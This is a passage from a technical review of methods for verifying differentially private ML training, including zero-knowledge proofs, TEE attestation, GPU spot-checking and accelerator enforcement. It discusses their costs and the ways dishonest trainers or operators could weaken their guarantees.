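*VeriDP* makes the result much easier to check. Each training step's proof also verifies the previous step's proof, so the final proof covers the whole run. That proof is about 4 kilobytes, and anyone can verify it in 2–5 milliseconds, whereas Confidential-DPproof's certificate convinces only the auditor who took part.

Producing the proof is still expensive. The table gives the times for 20 batches on one core of a laptop processor.

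| Network | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 101,770 | 53 seconds |
| Small image network | 421,642 | 3.6 minutes |
| ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 86 minutes |

Earlier audits trained a CIFAR-10 classifier for 2,500 steps. For ResNet18, that many batches of the same size would take about a week.

In the federated version, each client trains with DP-SGD on its own records and sends its update with a proof. The server checks the proof before adding the update to the average. A hospital probably has enough computing power for this, but a phone does not. Because each client adds its own noise, the model also loses more accuracy than it would with central noise.

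Two details of the design could weaken the guarantee. First, the listed steps prove that every record in a batch belongs to the committed dataset, but they don't prove that the trainer picked the batch at random, and the stated ε of 2.92 depends on the sampling rate. Second, the program looks up the sine and cosine for the Box–Muller formula in a table of 256 angles. Unless it interpolates between them, each pair of noise values, plotted as a point, lies in one of only 256 directions from the origin. Someone who sees a noisy update and knows the other records could subtract the gradient sum with and without the target's record, then check which remainder fits those directions. This leak would be much larger than the tiny increase in δ that Abdolmaleki and colleagues attribute to such numerical errors.

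Instead of requiring a proof of every step, *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) has the trainer prove that the gradient is close to zero at the end of each phase of training. If the loss curves upward strongly everywhere, this shows that the parameters are near the single best solution, however the trainer found them. This doesn't work for ordinary neural networks, where the gradient can be close to zero at many points.

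When several servers add noise together, checking each one separately isn't enough. If one server adds z and another adds −z, each has drawn from the correct distribution, but their noise cancels. Sun and He prevent this by splitting each server's seed between the server and a verifier. An earlier protocol took over 30 minutes to release a single number with ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Sun and He's protocol produces proofs between 50 and about 4 million times faster, with the largest gains at the strictest privacy budgets. It covers queries such as counts, but not model training.

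A dishonest server can also add far too much noise and ruin the model. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a check for this in a system with three servers. The servers add two secret noise vectors together, and the third server sees only the sum. It stops the protocol if the sum is inconsistent with the expected result. This check has much less overhead than generating the noise jointly under encryption, but it relies on the servers and gives outsiders no proof.

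### Google's attested training program

Google's 2026 keyboard system relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs) instead of proofs. Daly and colleagues describe how a device's data reaches the training program:

1. The device gets an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in TEEs.
2. It checks that a public log lists both the key service's software and an access policy. The policy contains the full text of the training program and hashes of the software that runs it.
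3. It encrypts its data, ties the data to that policy and uploads it.
4. The key service gives the decryption key only to a TEE that proves it is running exactly what the policy lists.
5. The program trains the model, adds the noise and releases the result.

Anyone can read the program in the log and check how it clips, adds noise and calculates the budget. They can also rebuild the surrounding software from its public source code and compare the hashes. In an example policy, the program stops if its zCDP would exceed 0.58. With Google's older system, outsiders could inspect the software on the phone but not what the server did.

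The hardware proves which program ran, but someone still has to judge whether that program is private. To demonstrate the programming interface, Daly and colleagues include a short program that adds a random whole number from −10 to 10 to a sum. The TEE would run this program correctly even though it isn't private. If one person can change the sum by 1, then on average one run in 21 gives a result that would be impossible without that person's data.

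Crashes can also weaken privacy. Suppose a program publishes a model every 10 rounds and fails during round 206. If it restarted from round 190, it would publish the model for round 200 again with fresh noise, and an attacker could average the two versions to reduce the noise. An operator could cause crashes on purpose. To prevent this, the program saves its encrypted state after every round, and the key service records which state belongs to the latest release. After the crash in round 206, the program can restart only from rounds 200 to 205.

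Repeating the same noise would not solve the problem. As Eichner and colleagues point out, an operator who controls the inputs could run the program once with a person's data and once without it. Subtracting one result from the other would cancel the noise and leave that person's contribution.

The system still has several limits:

- **Model size:** Google has trained models of up to 10 million parameters with it. Much larger ones may need GPUs inside the protected system.
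- **Side channels:** Eichner and colleagues left attacks based on timing or memory use outside their original design, along with physical attacks on the hardware and flaws in the processor.
- **Unpublished code:** The operator can load private code at run time to transform each user's data. The public program clips and adds noise afterwards, so the formal guarantee can still hold, but outsiders can't see what this code does, and it could leak data through side channels.
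- **Expiry:** The key service is supposed to make uploads unreadable after a set time, but Google describes this only as a best effort.
- **Sampling:** The operator sees which uploads each round uses, so the stated budget can't yet benefit from random sampling.

Eichner and colleagues argue that the privacy claims hold if either the hardware works as promised or nobody has compromised the rest of the platform. But Google runs the rest of the platform, so users who don't trust Google depend entirely on the AMD and Intel processors.

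### GPUs and accelerators

Most operators train on GPUs, and few GPUs have a suitable trusted execution environment (TEE). *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu et al., 2026) reports that only the newest hardware, such as Nvidia's B200, has full support across processor and GPU. The H100 and H200 have to pass data through encrypted buffers, which slows training substantially, and the A100 has no TEE at all. Training language models entirely in a protected CPU was 8.0 to 9.2 times slower.

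Ge and colleagues split training between an unprotected GPU and a TEE on the CPU. The GPU computes, clips and adds up the gradients. The TEE keeps the random seed and the model, adds the noise, and recomputes some randomly chosen steps to check the GPU. Training this way took only 4.4–14.9% longer than ordinary private training on a GPU.

The overhead is low because the TEE checks only some of the steps. Checking 6% of them would give it about a 95% chance of catching a trainer who cheated in 50 steps, but only a 6% chance of catching one who cheated in a single step. Ge and colleagues tested forged gradients designed to make the model more accurate. With fewer than 50 forged steps, accuracy hardly improved and membership attacks worked no better.

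A trainer who wants to leak a record might need only one training step. An honest sum of 1,000 clipped gradients can be up to 1,000 C long, so the TEE can't reject a forged sum of that length for being too long. With σ = 1, a forged sum pointing in a direction that encodes the record could be 1,000 times as large as the noise in that direction. Ge and colleagues don't claim to have covered every attack, and their certificate is weaker than a proof that every step followed DP-SGD.

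GPUs and CPUs also round numbers differently, so the TEE has to tolerate small differences, and a cheater can hide small changes among them. Ge and colleagues keep a running total of the differences found in the checked steps and cap that total.

*DataGuard* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite situation, in which a hospital has to run a training program from a company it doesn't trust. It proposes an accelerator chip that marks data as safe to leave only after adding noise to it and checking its length against the clipping norm. The chip also counts the rounds, so the program can't exceed the hospital's privacy budget. The program can otherwise run any computation, but even raw patient records would have to go through the same clipping and noise as a gradient before leaving.

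In simulations, this slowed training by less than 0.3%. The hospital still has to trust the chip and its own system software, which generates the noise. The basic version adds up the epsilons of all the rounds, which uses up the privacy budget quickly. An extension enforces random sampling, which allows tighter accounting. Both versions add all the noise at the client, with the usual loss of accuracy.

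| System | Tested on | Cost | What a verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | About 100 hours for 225 steps | Cryptography |
| VeriDP | Up to 11.2 million parameters | 86 minutes for 20 batches of the largest model | Cryptography |
| Google's system | Up to 10 million parameters | Faster than Google's older system | The processor makers |
| Ge and colleagues | Language models and an image classifier | 4.4–14.9% more time on language models | The processor maker, and that rare cheating does little harm |
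| DataGuard | Simulated chips | Under 0.3% more time | The chip maker and the client's system software |

### What neither route proves

Neither a proof nor an attestation shows that the mathematics behind ε is right. Shamsabadi and colleagues explicitly exclude the accounting method and its theory from their protocol. An error in either would produce a valid certificate for a false privacy budget. So would a program that clips each message's contribution when the operator has promised to protect each person.

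Even a valid proof can give a person little protection if the trainer manipulates the data before committing to it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) describes a trainer that copies a target's record several times before committing to the dataset. The proof is still correct, but the noise hides only one copy. The simple rule for group privacy multiplies ε by the number of copies, so with 20 copies, a certified ε of 0.55 becomes a guarantee of only ε = 11 for that person. A trainer could also write one patient's diagnosis into everyone else's records before committing, so that removing that patient's own record would hide almost nothing.

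For audits of accuracy, Luck and colleagues recommend that the auditor reveal the test data only after the trainer has committed to the model. That doesn't help here, because the trainer has to supply the training data. They suggest that each person sign their record with their own digital key, and that the trainer prove each record has a different signer. This would stop the copying, but nobody has shown how to do it efficiently, or that it would stop other kinds of manipulation.

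Google's system avoids some of this risk because devices upload their data directly and the program can limit what each one contributes. It doesn't verify that the data is genuine, so a device could still upload invented text to influence the model.

The two routes also differ in who can see the data. In Confidential-DPproof, the trainer holds all the records, and the proof covers only what the finished model reveals about them. The trainer could still read the records or train a second model without noise. Google's system is designed to hide the uploads from the operator as well.

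The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees, SP 800-226, in 2025. They arrange the things to check as a pyramid, in which each level depends on the ones below. Evaluators start at the top with ε and the privacy unit. They then check whether the algorithm and its implementation are correct, including how the software rounds its noise. The lower levels cover the security of the raw data, who can access it, and how much the organisation exposed when collecting it. An evaluator who accepts a proof or attestation for the implementation still has to check the other levels.
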